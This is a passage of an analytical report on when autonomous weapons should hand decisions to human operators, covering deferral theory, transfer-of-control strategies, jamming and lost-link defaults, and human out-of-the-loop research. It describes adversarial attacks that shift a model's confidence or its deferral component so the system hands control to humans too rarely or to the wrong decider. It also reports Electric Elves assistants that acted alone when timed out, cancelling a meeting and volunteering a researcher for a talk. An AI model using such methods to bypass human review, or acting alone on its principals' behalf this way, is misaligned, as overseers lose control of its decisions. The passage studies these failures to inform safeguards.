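To estimate *u*, the software would need to represent who the people are, how the blast would affect them and what the army would gain by destroying the vehicle. In 2015, the U.S. Air Force scientists wrote that automation had trouble even with how objects relate to one another and to a system's broader goals. AI models have improved a lot since then, and one that can describe a whole scene might well pick out the people by the barn without a special rule. But it still couldn't determine the vehicle's military value from the image. That value might depend on whether the vehicle is blocking a bridge that a brigade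 has to cross within the hour, and the commander may have learned this after the munition took off.

Learning to defer partly avoids the problem. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who has information that the machine lacks, and they say it is hard to work out when to defer without that information. Given enough past cases, the software might learn that operators often refuse to attack when people stand near a vehicle. It could then refer such scenes to an operator without having any concept of excessive harm.

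This could work for situations that recur. It fails when nothing in the image indicates the decisive fact, as with the bridge. It also requires training examples with agreed answers. A photograph of a frog has a correct label, but two careful commanders may disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

### Enemies who provoke or prevent requests

An enemy who can control when the weapon refers a decision to its operator doesn't have to defeat its classifier. If a cheap plywood rocket launcher closely matches the target profile, the weapon gives it a high score and attacks without a referral. A camouflage net that completely hides a real launcher leaves the weapon with no target to refer, while one that hides half of it lowers the score and triggers a request to the operator.

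Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, made small digital changes to images that raised or lowered models' confidence without changing the labels they chose. A weapon attacked this way would hand over control too rarely if its confidence were raised, and too often if it were lowered. Someone who monitored only the accuracy of the labels would not notice the attack. Obadinma tested a wide range of defences and found that they had significant limitations. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) argues that defences which protect a model's accuracy don't sufficiently protect its calibration, and that an attacker could use this to force a system out of service.

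The component that chooses who decides is also vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that assigned each CIFAR-100 photograph to a model or to one of three simulated experts, one of them weak. They altered only the images that the assigning component received, so the experts judged as well as before.

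| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Standard system | Hardened system |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that sends cases to the wrong decider | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that steers cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The hardening that Montreuil and colleagues propose prevents much of the damage, but it lowers performance by almost six points when nobody is attacking. These attacks depend on precise changes to digital images. An enemy on a battlefield would use paint, nets and heat sources, which the weapon would see through haze and from changing angles. The figures therefore show that the weakness exists, but not how often an enemy could exploit it.

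An enemy can overload the operator without knowing anything about the software. If each request takes her 90 seconds, she can answer 40 an hour. Her munitions might normally send 20 an hour. An enemy who scatters 60 half-covered decoy vehicles across the area could raise that to 80 an hour, and half the requests would go unanswered. If the munitions break off when nobody replies, the decoys will have protected the real launchers among them.

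The weapon could instead follow Chow's rule and assign a higher penalty to referring a decision when the operator is busy. This would raise the threshold for referral, so the weapon would decide alone in cases it would otherwise have referred. A system that tracks the operator's fatigue would react in much the same way. The enemy could therefore make the weapon decide alone just when the area is full of confusing objects. A sudden surge in requests is easy to detect, however, and a commander could respond by recalling the whole group.

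### Limits that need no self-knowledge

Some engineers would avoid much of this difficulty with hard-coded limits. When its forty minutes are up, the munition stops attacking, however confident its classifier is. It needs a clock for this, not an estimate of its own competence. Testers can check the rule fairly completely, and no amount of paint on a vehicle will change the time. Tight limits also reduce the number of surprises, since less can change in forty minutes and five kilometres than in a day and a province. (Whether the law should require such limits is a separate question.)

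Other limits depend more on the weapon's sensors. A map boundary needs an accurate position, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation. A limit to tracked vehicles with hot engines needs a classifier, which brings back all the calibration problems. The rule "refer the case if people stand within fifty metres" needs a detector for people, and it has no effect if the detector misses a family under the trees.

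Hard-coded limits also miss cases that nobody anticipated, so designers can combine them with the statistical methods. Suppose the limits catch 60% of hard cases and a novelty detector catches half of the rest. The weapon then recognises 80% of them, and if the other four steps of a handover each succeed 90% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 52% of the time. This assumes that the detector does as well on the cases the limits miss as on any others. It may do worse, because the detector may also classify as ordinary a scene for which the engineers saw no reason to write a rule.

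## Who should receive control, and what if nobody answers?

When a weapon's software classes a decision as too hard, it has to select whom to ask, how long to wait and what to do if nobody answers. The most capable person is not always the best choice, because their answer can arrive too late to help. If nobody answers, the weapon still does something, even if it only circles until its battery runs out.

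### Why asking once and waiting failed

Much of the theory about transferring control to humans comes from work on office software. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that their research group at the University of Southern California used every day. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one person, rescheduling meetings, ordering lunch and helping to find speakers for research talks.

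An early version of Friday learned from its user's past answers when to decide for itself and when to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and when none came, the other people in the meeting wasted time sitting in the room.

The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but there were some dramatic failures. When the time ran out, one Friday was forced to choose and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. Other failures had different causes. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule didn't account for the nuisance of repeated delays.

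The first design had no plan for when nobody answered. In that case, the second returned the decision to the same software, which had passed it to a human because it was likely to choose wrongly. A weapon that fires if nobody responds within a fixed time would have the same flaw.

### Choosing a sequence of actions

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single transfer with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions that the software follows until it or a human makes the decision. In their notation, A means the software decides alone, H means it asks the human, and D means it changes the arrangements around the decision to gain time, for example by moving a meeting back 15 minutes. Under the strategy H(5)A, the software asks the human, waits for up to five minutes and then decides alone. Under ADH, it first tries to decide alone, then gains time, then asks the human.

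To compare strategies, they calculate each one's expected utility, which is its average value over everything that might happen. A decision made at time *t* is worth its expected quality *Q*(*t*) minus the cost *W*(*t*) of having waited until then. Quality covers both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Since nobody knows when an answer will come, the formula weights each moment by *P*(*t*), the probability density of an answer at that moment:

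*EU* = ∫₀^∞ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

If the machine takes the decision back at time *T*, the integral stops at *T*. A second term covers the cases where nobody has replied by then. It is the probability of no reply by *T*, multiplied by the difference between the quality of the machine's own decision and the penalty for waiting until *T*. A D action carries its own penalty, but afterwards the waiting penalty grows as if less time had passed.

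The formula scores an existing strategy. To find the best strategy, the researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices with uncertain results. The designer lists the states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. An algorithm works out the best action in every state, taking into account what could happen later.

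A small invented case shows the reasoning. The user's answer is worth 10 and Friday's own decision 6, and in any five-minute period the user has a 50% chance of replying. Waiting costs 0.5 in the first period, 1 in the second and 3 in the third, when everyone is already in the room. The calculation starts at the end:

- In the third period, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 5. Deciding alone is worth 6, so Friday should decide.
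- In the second period, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7, so Friday should keep waiting.
- In the first period, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 = 8, so Friday should ask.

The best strategy is to ask, wait for two periods and then decide alone. The real model had 2,800 states for each meeting, partly because it divided time finely and tracked where the user was. Location mattered because people took an average of five minutes to reply at their workstations but an hour on a handheld device.

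### What the theory found

No strategy was best in every situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a utility of 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, deciding alone and asking first both had a utility of 14.6, and adding a delay reduced it to 7.7. A delay helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. It doesn't help much when the person is almost certain to answer soon or very unlikely to answer.

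The researchers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy involved more than one transfer. It was usually best to leave the decision with the most capable member when waiting did very little harm, and to give that member a brief chance before taking the decision back when the harm rose quickly.

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the software monitored nearly 700 meetings. According to the researchers, the new method never repeated the earlier failures, and its remaining mistakes were mostly requests made a few minutes too early. But the users belonged to the group that built the system, and the model treated any human answer as correct. The deployment also involved meetings, which people can rebook after a cancellation, rather than weapons.

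As the harm from waiting increased, Friday at first asked a person more often, then less often. When waiting would do a lot of harm, the risk of a slow reply was too great, so Friday decided alone even though its decisions were poor. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to use the method in a weapon.

### When a slow reply favours firing

The munition circling above the barn can use the same formula. A human decision is worth 10, the machine's own decision is worth 6, and each second of waiting costs 0.2 because the vehicle may leave and the battery is running down. If the operator takes *τ* seconds to reply on average, asking is worth

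10 − 0.2 × *τ*

Asking is better than acting alone only if it yields more than 6, which requires a mean reply time under 20 seconds. Asking yields 8 if the mean is 10 seconds. If the mean is 30 seconds, it yields only 4, so by this formula the machine should act alone.

That is sensible for an office assistant. But if the munition acts alone, it may kill the eight or nine people by the vehicle because the operator needed half a minute to think. People also tend to take longer over hard cases, so the formula can increasingly favour leaving the human out as the need for human judgement grows.

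The harm is also hard to see in the value of 6. Suppose that a correct decision is worth 10, a wrongful attack is worth −30, and the machine is right nine times in ten. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. Under the formula, the machine decides alone, with a 10% chance of a wrongful attack, to avoid a wait of 30 seconds. If someone sets the value of a wrongful attack at −70 instead, the machine's decision is worth only 2, and asking a human is the better choice whenever the mean reply time is under 40 seconds. Whoever chooses that number largely decides how often the weapon fires without asking.

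A time limit doesn't solve this problem. If the operator is equally likely to reply in every second, however long the silence has lasted, then asking for up to *T* seconds and acting alone afterwards is worth

6 + (4 − 0.2*τ*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*))

If the mean reply time is 10 seconds, the first bracket is positive, so a longer limit always increases the value and the weapon should never take the decision back. At 30 seconds the bracket is negative, and the best limit is zero. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that if the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, a machine that has rightly handed over a decision should leave it with the human. Taking it back makes sense only if the situation gets worse during the wait, for example because the battery is about to run out, or if silence suggests that nobody is there.

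Buying time can help more. The munition might climb and move away, which costs 1 in battery power and a poorer view but reduces the cost of waiting to 0.05 a second because the people below are less likely to notice it. With a mean reply of 30 seconds, asking is then worth 10 − 1 − 0.05 × 30 = 7.5, so the weapon should ask. (In the researchers' own model, a D action sets the clock back and leaves the rate alone, which helps only if waiting costs accelerate.)

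### A rule that outranks the score

An army could instead forbid the weapon to fire without an answer from a human, whatever the formula yields. Scerri and colleagues built such rules into Electric Elves after some users asked for more control. Some barred their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime or from acting alone in certain situations.

These rules take priority over utility, so no gain in utility can justify an exception. The software first rejects any plan that could break a prohibition, then prefers plans that meet more of the user's positive requirements, and only then compares expected utilities.

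In the munition's case, the rule removes the option of letting the machine decide, which is worth 6. If breaking off is worth 2 and the mean reply takes 30 seconds, the weapon asks a human, because asking is worth 4. It would break off without asking only if the mean reply took more than 40 seconds. By the army's own values, the rule loses 2 points at 30 seconds. But the 6 is an estimate, and an overconfident classifier makes it too high. If the machine's decision is really worth 3, the rule gains 1 point.

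Prohibitions also affect earlier decisions. If every action in some state is forbidden, the software treats the state as forbidden too and avoids any action that might lead there. Suppose an army forbids the munition to attack without an answer and also forbids it to crash in a village. The software must then keep the munition from flying so far over the village that a low battery would force it to attack or crash there.

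Scerri and colleagues proved that their algorithm follows such rules whenever the model allows it, but the proof applies only within the model. If the software accepts a forged message as the operator's approval, or classifies a village as farmland, the weapon can break a rule even though its calculations satisfy it.

### Several weapons, one operator

The 2002 theory deals with one decision at a time. The researchers pointed out that a person who receives many decisions is less likely to respond promptly to any of them.

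Two years later, in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) applied the strategies to a large number of unmanned aircraft and a small number of people, whose task was to make key decisions about coordination. They divided the team's work into explicit roles so that the software could work out when human input on each role might be useful. A program they called a mobile agent carried the open question around the group until it got a human's input or made the decision itself. They described their results as initial.

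Weapons that calculate separately can overload a person even if none makes a mistake. Suppose five munitions send requests at the same moment and the operator takes 10 seconds over each. Each munition calculates using a 10-second reply time, which makes a reply worth 8. But the replies arrive after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds and are worth 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, an average of 4. If all five had acted alone, the average would have been 6. If they were barred from firing without an answer and their software accounted for the queue, the first three would wait for answers and the other two would break off, for an average of 4.4.

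An operator who is idle half the time can still reply too slowly, because requests sometimes arrive close together and have to wait. If requests arrive at random and her handling times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, the mean reply time, including any wait, is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the number of requests she can handle per second and *λ* is the number that arrive per second. With one request every 20 seconds on average, she is busy half the time and the mean reply time is 1/(0.1 − 0.05) = 20 seconds, which is the limit in the munition's case. With one every 15 seconds, it is 30 seconds.

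In the war in Ukraine, a strike by a single small drone typically involves three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides on the attack. This is far from one person supervising many weapons. Autonomy is attractive partly because it would reduce the number of people needed, but each reduction makes it more likely that a weapon will have to wait for someone to take control.

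Who should receive control also depends on the question. Any trained observer may be able to identify a launcher, while a legal judgement may need the commander. A strategy can name a deputy in case the first person is busy, but a single jammer can cut off both people if they rely on the same radio mast.

### Handing over to another machine

A second machine, such as a drone with a different view of the barn or software at a command post with reports from other sensors, could respond almost at once. If its decision is worth 7 and takes one second, passing the decision on yields 7 − 0.2 = 6.8, compared with 6 from the first machine and 4 from a human who takes 30 seconds.

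How much a second system helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each system errs in 10% of cases, so the first gets 100 out of 1,000 wrong. Even if it detected all 100 errors and passed those cases on, the second system would get 10 of them wrong if the two systems' errors were independent, and 60 wrong if it failed in 60% of the cases where the first one fails.

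An ordinary test of the second system would not reveal this. Its overall error rate is still 10%, because it gets only 40 of the other 900 cases wrong, or about 4%. Testers have to run the second system on the first system's failures to find the overlap.

A weapon and its automated backup are likely to share some errors, since classifiers often learn from the same images and fog affects every camera in the area. A different kind of sensor helps more than a second copy of the same software. For example, an infrared camera may show that a plywood decoy launcher has no warm engine.

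The army could also use the second system as a check and call a human only when the two disagree. If there are just two possible answers, the systems in this example disagree in 80 of 1,000 cases. The first system is wrong in 40 of those, so they are useful cases for an operator to review. But the systems agree in the 60 cases where both are wrong, so no operator reviews those.

Agreement between machines also doesn't settle whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If the second machine is uncertain too, it has to refer the decision again. These referrals must end with a human's answer or a default action.

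### Silence, jamming and delay

A weapon that receives no answer can't easily determine why. The operator may still be thinking, the request may never have reached her, or her answer may have been lost on the way back. A jammer drowns out a receiver, so one near the target may block orders to the munition while the munition's video still reaches the operator. She could then see the people by the barn and order the munition to break off, but it wouldn't receive the order.

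Silence is some evidence that the link is dead. Suppose that the link works in 80% of cases, and that replies then take 10 seconds on average. In the other 20%, it is dead. Waiting is better at first, but after about 14 seconds of silence the chance that the link works has fallen to 50%. The chance of an answer in the next second is then about 5%, and the expected gain of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 barely offsets the expected loss from waiting. After that, acting alone is better under the formula.

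Without a prohibition on firing, a munition that had requested a human decision would attack without one if an enemy or an accident blocked the link for 14 seconds. If firing were prohibited and breaking off had a value of 2, the munition would wait about 25 seconds and then break off. An enemy would then have a good reason to jam the link, because jamming would protect the target.

Delay is a problem even when every message gets through. If the link adds a total delay of two seconds, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h will travel about 28 metres between the moment shown in the operator's picture and the arrival of her order, plus however far it moves while she decides. This hardly matters if the vehicle is parked, but it could matter a lot if the vehicle is approaching a crowded crossroads.

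A provider can also withdraw a link. A military analyst told the Kyiv Independent that the Starlink satellite service is almost impossible to jam, but Russian forces lost nearly all use of it after they were effectively cut off. An army that uses a commercial network to hand control to a human therefore needs the company's continued consent.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, drone makers have responded to jamming mostly by letting the drone complete an attack that a human has begun. The operator finds a target on the video and marks it. Software then tracks the object and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. Engineers call this terminal guidance, and soldiers often call it target lock.

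Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that jamming is only one reason drones lose contact with their operators (relayed in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*). The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive or sharp manoeuvre can turn its antenna away from the satellite. The attack itself can therefore break the connection when a late order to stop would matter most.

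Autonomous navigation appears to have a large military benefit. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that about 10% to 20% of strikes succeed without it and 70% to 80% succeed with it. One or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in high figures, and it notes that the drones are not very precise. Even so, with a gain of that size, a commander would not want a drone to abandon its mission whenever its link fails.

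The same study gives an average target recognition range of about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. At an illustrative speed of 100 km/h, a drone needs 36 seconds to cover 1 km. If the link fails at the start of that run, the operator cannot revoke their decision. In that time, a family could walk up to the vehicle, or the tracker could lose the target behind smoke and lock on to a similar one.

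Control here passes from a person to a machine, so this is not a handover. A human has already picked the target, which leaves the machine less to decide than an autonomous weapon has. Until 2023, the Pentagon's directive included a provision on lost communications that would have allowed this.

In most accounts, people still choose the targets. Zhluktenko said that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a considerable degree. Valle's Norwegian report, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), describes pilots flying drones by hand until the last stretch. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026) gives a similar account, but it relies on the same interview with Zhluktenko, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also describes a module, TFL-1, that soldiers can fit to different drones so that they fly the last stretch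 autonomously.

According to UNIAN, Ukraine has stated that some drones that lost their signal in Operation Spiderweb followed a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. If no person had picked out the particular aircraft, those drones selected and attacked targets by themselves. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. If the drone then attacks without human approval, it is an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, even though an operator flew it most of the way.

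Evidence about Russia is less consistent. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, wrote in August 2025 that Russian systems remained "primarily operator-driven" despite claims of full autonomy. In 2026, CSIS wrote in one passage that nobody had fielded a drone that could complete the whole process alone, though Russia's V2U had come closest. In another, it wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. Outsiders have little way to check, because the wreckage of a drone that chose its own target can look the same as the wreckage of one guided by a pilot.

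### What to do when no answer comes

Terminal guidance makes "continue" the default action. The expert quoted by UNN warned that if a drone has to fly 200 km alone and its system makes an error, it may endanger friendly troops or civilians. Other defaults also carry risks.

| Default action | Suits | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: keep circling and asking | A brief loss of contact | The battery is low, or enemy gunners can see the weapon |
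| Return to base | A weapon with enough fuel and a reliable position | An enemy follows it to the launch site or falsifies its navigation signals |
| Break off the attack | A target that can wait | The target is about to kill someone, or the weapon is already diving and will come down nearby |
| Self-destruct | A weapon high above open ground | People are below, or the enemy can destroy a whole stock of weapons by jamming them |
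| Continue the attack | A target that a human approved moments ago | Nobody approved the target, or the scene has changed since |

Several of these actions only postpone the question. A weapon can hold only until its battery runs out. Breaking off the attack spares the target but leaves an armed munition in the air without a destination. A designer therefore needs a sequence, such as holding for a minute, then returning to base, then self-destructing over an empty field if the weapon can't get there. In Scerri and colleagues' terms, this is a transfer-of-control strategy whose last step is not A.

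The best default can also change during a single flight. Before anyone has approved a target, breaking off means missing an opportunity. Ten seconds after approval, with the target vehicle alone in a field, continuing is close to what the operator ordered, but after five minutes it may not be. An approval with an expiry time would let the software treat these cases differently by checking a clock, which is much easier than judging whether a scene has changed.

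An enemy who learns what a weapon does by default when it loses contact can exploit that behavior. If munitions break off their attack, the enemy can protect itself by jamming the link. If they return, their flight path reveals where they came from. Making the default unpredictable would undermine these tactics, but the commander would also be unable to predict what the weapon will do.

Holding fire can be the most dangerous choice for a defensive weapon under attack. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, detected 6 km from a ship, arrives in 20 seconds. If the ship's gun needs the last 8 seconds to shoot it down, the crew has 12 seconds to answer a request for permission to fire. With a mean reply time of 10 seconds and the constant chance of a reply assumed earlier, there is about a 30% chance that nobody answers in time, which would leave the ship undefended if the gun cannot fire without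 permission.

Firing without an answer protects the ship but endangers anyone the radar mistakes for a missile. That danger depends on where the ship is. In a war zone far from civilian air routes, almost every fast object heading for the ship may be a missile, while near an airport in peacetime hardly any will be. A captain can set the gun to fire unless told otherwise in the first case and to hold fire unless told otherwise in the second. But the setting stays the same until someone changes it, even after the ship has sailed from one area into the other.

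## Can people take back control they have given up?

When control passes from a weapon's software to its operator, she has to catch up with a situation the software has been handling. Psychologists have studied this out-of-the-loop problem since engineers began to automate factories and cockpits. People who resume a task that a machine has been doing tend to be slower and worse at it than people who never stopped.

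Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why in a short paper about industrial plants. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to replace him, but they leave him the tasks they do not know how to automate. One of these is checking a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than he can. If the machine also considers more factors than he can, and faster, he cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Jensen and Sharp's commander, who cannot repeat a weapon's cost-benefit analysis before it fires, would be in the same position.

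A more general version is the automation conundrum, which Mica Endsley, the former Air Force chief scientist, published in 2017. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) states that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Her figures for Google's self-driving test cars show how quickly people can lose practice at taking over. The cars averaged 1,244 miles between disengagements, when control goes back to the test driver, in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. At those rates, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would have taken over about ten times in 2015 and about twice in 2017.

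The conundrum doesn't mean that less reliable machines are safer. Let *N* be the number of engagements, *f* the share in which the software fails and *g* the share of those failures that the operator corrects. The number of failures that nobody corrects is

*U* = *N* × *f* × (1 − *g*)

Suppose the software fails in 1% of 10,000 engagements and an alert operator corrects 80 of the 100 failures, leaving 20. If engineers cut the failure rate to 0.1% and the operator, now out of practice, corrects only two of the 10 failures, eight remain. The army is better off with the more reliable weapon, but if it still assumed that the operator would correct 80% of failures, it would expect two uncorrected failures instead of eight.

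### Why attention fades

Vigilance, in this research, means watching for something that rarely happens. The Air Force scientists warned that it can decline after half an hour. Bainbridge, citing experiments published in 1950, similarly noted that even highly motivated people stop watching effectively after about that long if very little happens on the display. A classic remedy is to make operators write down readings at regular intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Alarms work better, though someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken.

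A handover request is a kind of alarm. An operator who trusts it doesn't need to watch six video feeds, because the munition will alert her. This helps whenever the system flags a case as hard. It doesn't help with confident mistakes like the school bus, and relying on the alarm gives her a good reason to stop watching for them.

Experiments on driving have found a similar difference. In two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, people in automated cars reacted quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often failed to react when the automation itself failed. They needed to intervene about every three minutes, so a long, dull wait cannot explain the misses.

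### Watching is different from doing

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people choose routes in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. The five conditions differed in how much the person controlled:

- The person chose alone.
- The system recommended a route and the person chose.
- The system chose and acted if the person agreed.
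- The system chose and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- The system chose and acted alone.

The system then failed, and everyone had to choose without it. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. They had noticed the basic information about as well as the others, but they understood less of what it meant for the task. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

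The third and fourth conditions resemble routine approval and a veto, respectively. Under handover, the weapon handles ordinary targets itself, as in the fifth condition, which left people least prepared. The operator of the munition over the barn might see the vehicle and the people clearly but, unlike someone who had been following the farm, not know that the vehicle has been there all morning.

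*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found a related drawback in another simulated control task. While the computer worked, people did best when it carried out their decisions for them, but those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

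A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes mixed early evidence on whether people notice failures better when automation is in control. In some flight experiments of the 1970s, pilots seemed to detect failures better when the autopilot was flying, perhaps because they had attention to spare. But experiments over five years at the University of Illinois consistently found that people who only monitored a system were slower to notice failures. People at the controls can feel a change in how the system responds, while people monitoring it have to see the change on a display.

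Automation can also hide signs of trouble from the operator. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller compensates for a fault as it develops, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer do so. A munition with a damaged fin might keep correcting its course, so the operator sees a smooth track on her map. She would learn of the damage only when the corrections stopped working, and would then have to control a munition that no longer flies as she expects.

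### Does more automation mean worse recovery?

Single experiments on this question often had too few participants to settle it, so in 2014 researchers pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it left less to the person, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later summarised and defended the meta-analysis.

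More automation improved performance when the system worked and made it worse when the system failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation with the degree of automation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. Situation awareness also fell as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29. Five of the nine experiments that measured how well people resumed the task found that more automation made resuming it harder.

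The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as it does in an autonomous weapon. Crossing that boundary had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and the −0.90 appears to come from just two experiments.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to trained professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots. These four experiments gave little support to the lumberjack effect. The controllers, for example, did neither better nor worse on any measure with more automation.

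In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators used a computerised system that could carry out varying amounts of a procedure for them. More automation did not make them significantly worse at dealing with a failure, and by one measure it improved their situation awareness.

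Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant stuck, but the computerised system kept working, so nobody had to manage without it. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues still accept that the strength of the effect in real workplaces is an open question.

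This matters a great deal for autonomous weapons because armies will give them to trained crews. In a handover, the software stops deciding and the operator has to continue without it, which most resembles the situation that the nuclear experiment left out. There is little evidence on whether experts handle that situation well or badly.

### Skills that nobody uses

An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few actions and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner. Such an operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or that they misjudged their own action.

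Mental skills fade too, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge noted concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The first people to supervise autonomous weapons may likewise be former drone pilots and gunners who have judged hundreds of targets, while their successors may have judged only the cases the software referred to them.

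A medical example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it for other examinations. The share in which doctors found a growth of this kind fell from about 28% to 22%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, call this the most direct evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI. However, the study was observational, so other changes in the clinics could have contributed.

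Margondai and colleagues offer a theory but no measurements. They propose that people who use AI gradually give up their autonomy without noticing, until they pass a "surrender threshold" beyond which it is hard to take back. Nobody has yet located this threshold or shown that it exists. The theory distinguishes a person's readiness to decide, which can recover within minutes or hours, from the underlying competence, which takes weeks or years to build or lose. Relearning a skill is faster than learning it the first time, but still too slow for someone who needs it at once. If this is right, rest would restore a tired operator's attention but not a lost ability to identify targets.

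Handover may reduce operators' skill in a distinct way. Bainbridge observed that removing the easy parts of a task can make the hard parts harder. An operator who sees only the strangest 5% of targets no longer learns what an ordinary farm or convoy looks like, which she needs to know to recognise what is strange. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, referring the 50 hard cases to the operator avoided 15 errors. If loss of practice raises her error rate on those cases from 10% to 25%, handover avoids only 50 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 7.5 errors, half as many.

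### Accepting the machine's answer

A munition that refers a case to a human will probably send its best guess, such as "rocket launcher, 60%", along with the video. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a guess without adequate checking.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how advice changes people's minds in a military task. The study surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some or all of the identifying features hidden.

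In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep their answer or switch, and they switched in 23% of these rounds. They had little reason to switch when the advice agreed with them, so they probably switched considerably more often than that when it disagreed.

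Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and their results fit this. Holding other factors constant, the probability of people switching their answer on the AI's advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, rose to 25% near the middle of the scale and fell to 16% for those with the most. The estimates at the high end of the scale are uncertain because there were few experts; only 25 of some 9,000 participants got full marks on both questions about AI.

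People switched about 3 percentage points more often in harder rounds. They switched more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the survey described the adviser as fully trained, but more often for the AI when it described the adviser as still in training. So if an army fields a new weapon with a warning that testing is incomplete, operators may still trust the weapon's guesses more than a new recruit's.

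Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures are not error rates. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Following advice may be sensible for someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart. A trained operator would have better reason to trust her own judgment.

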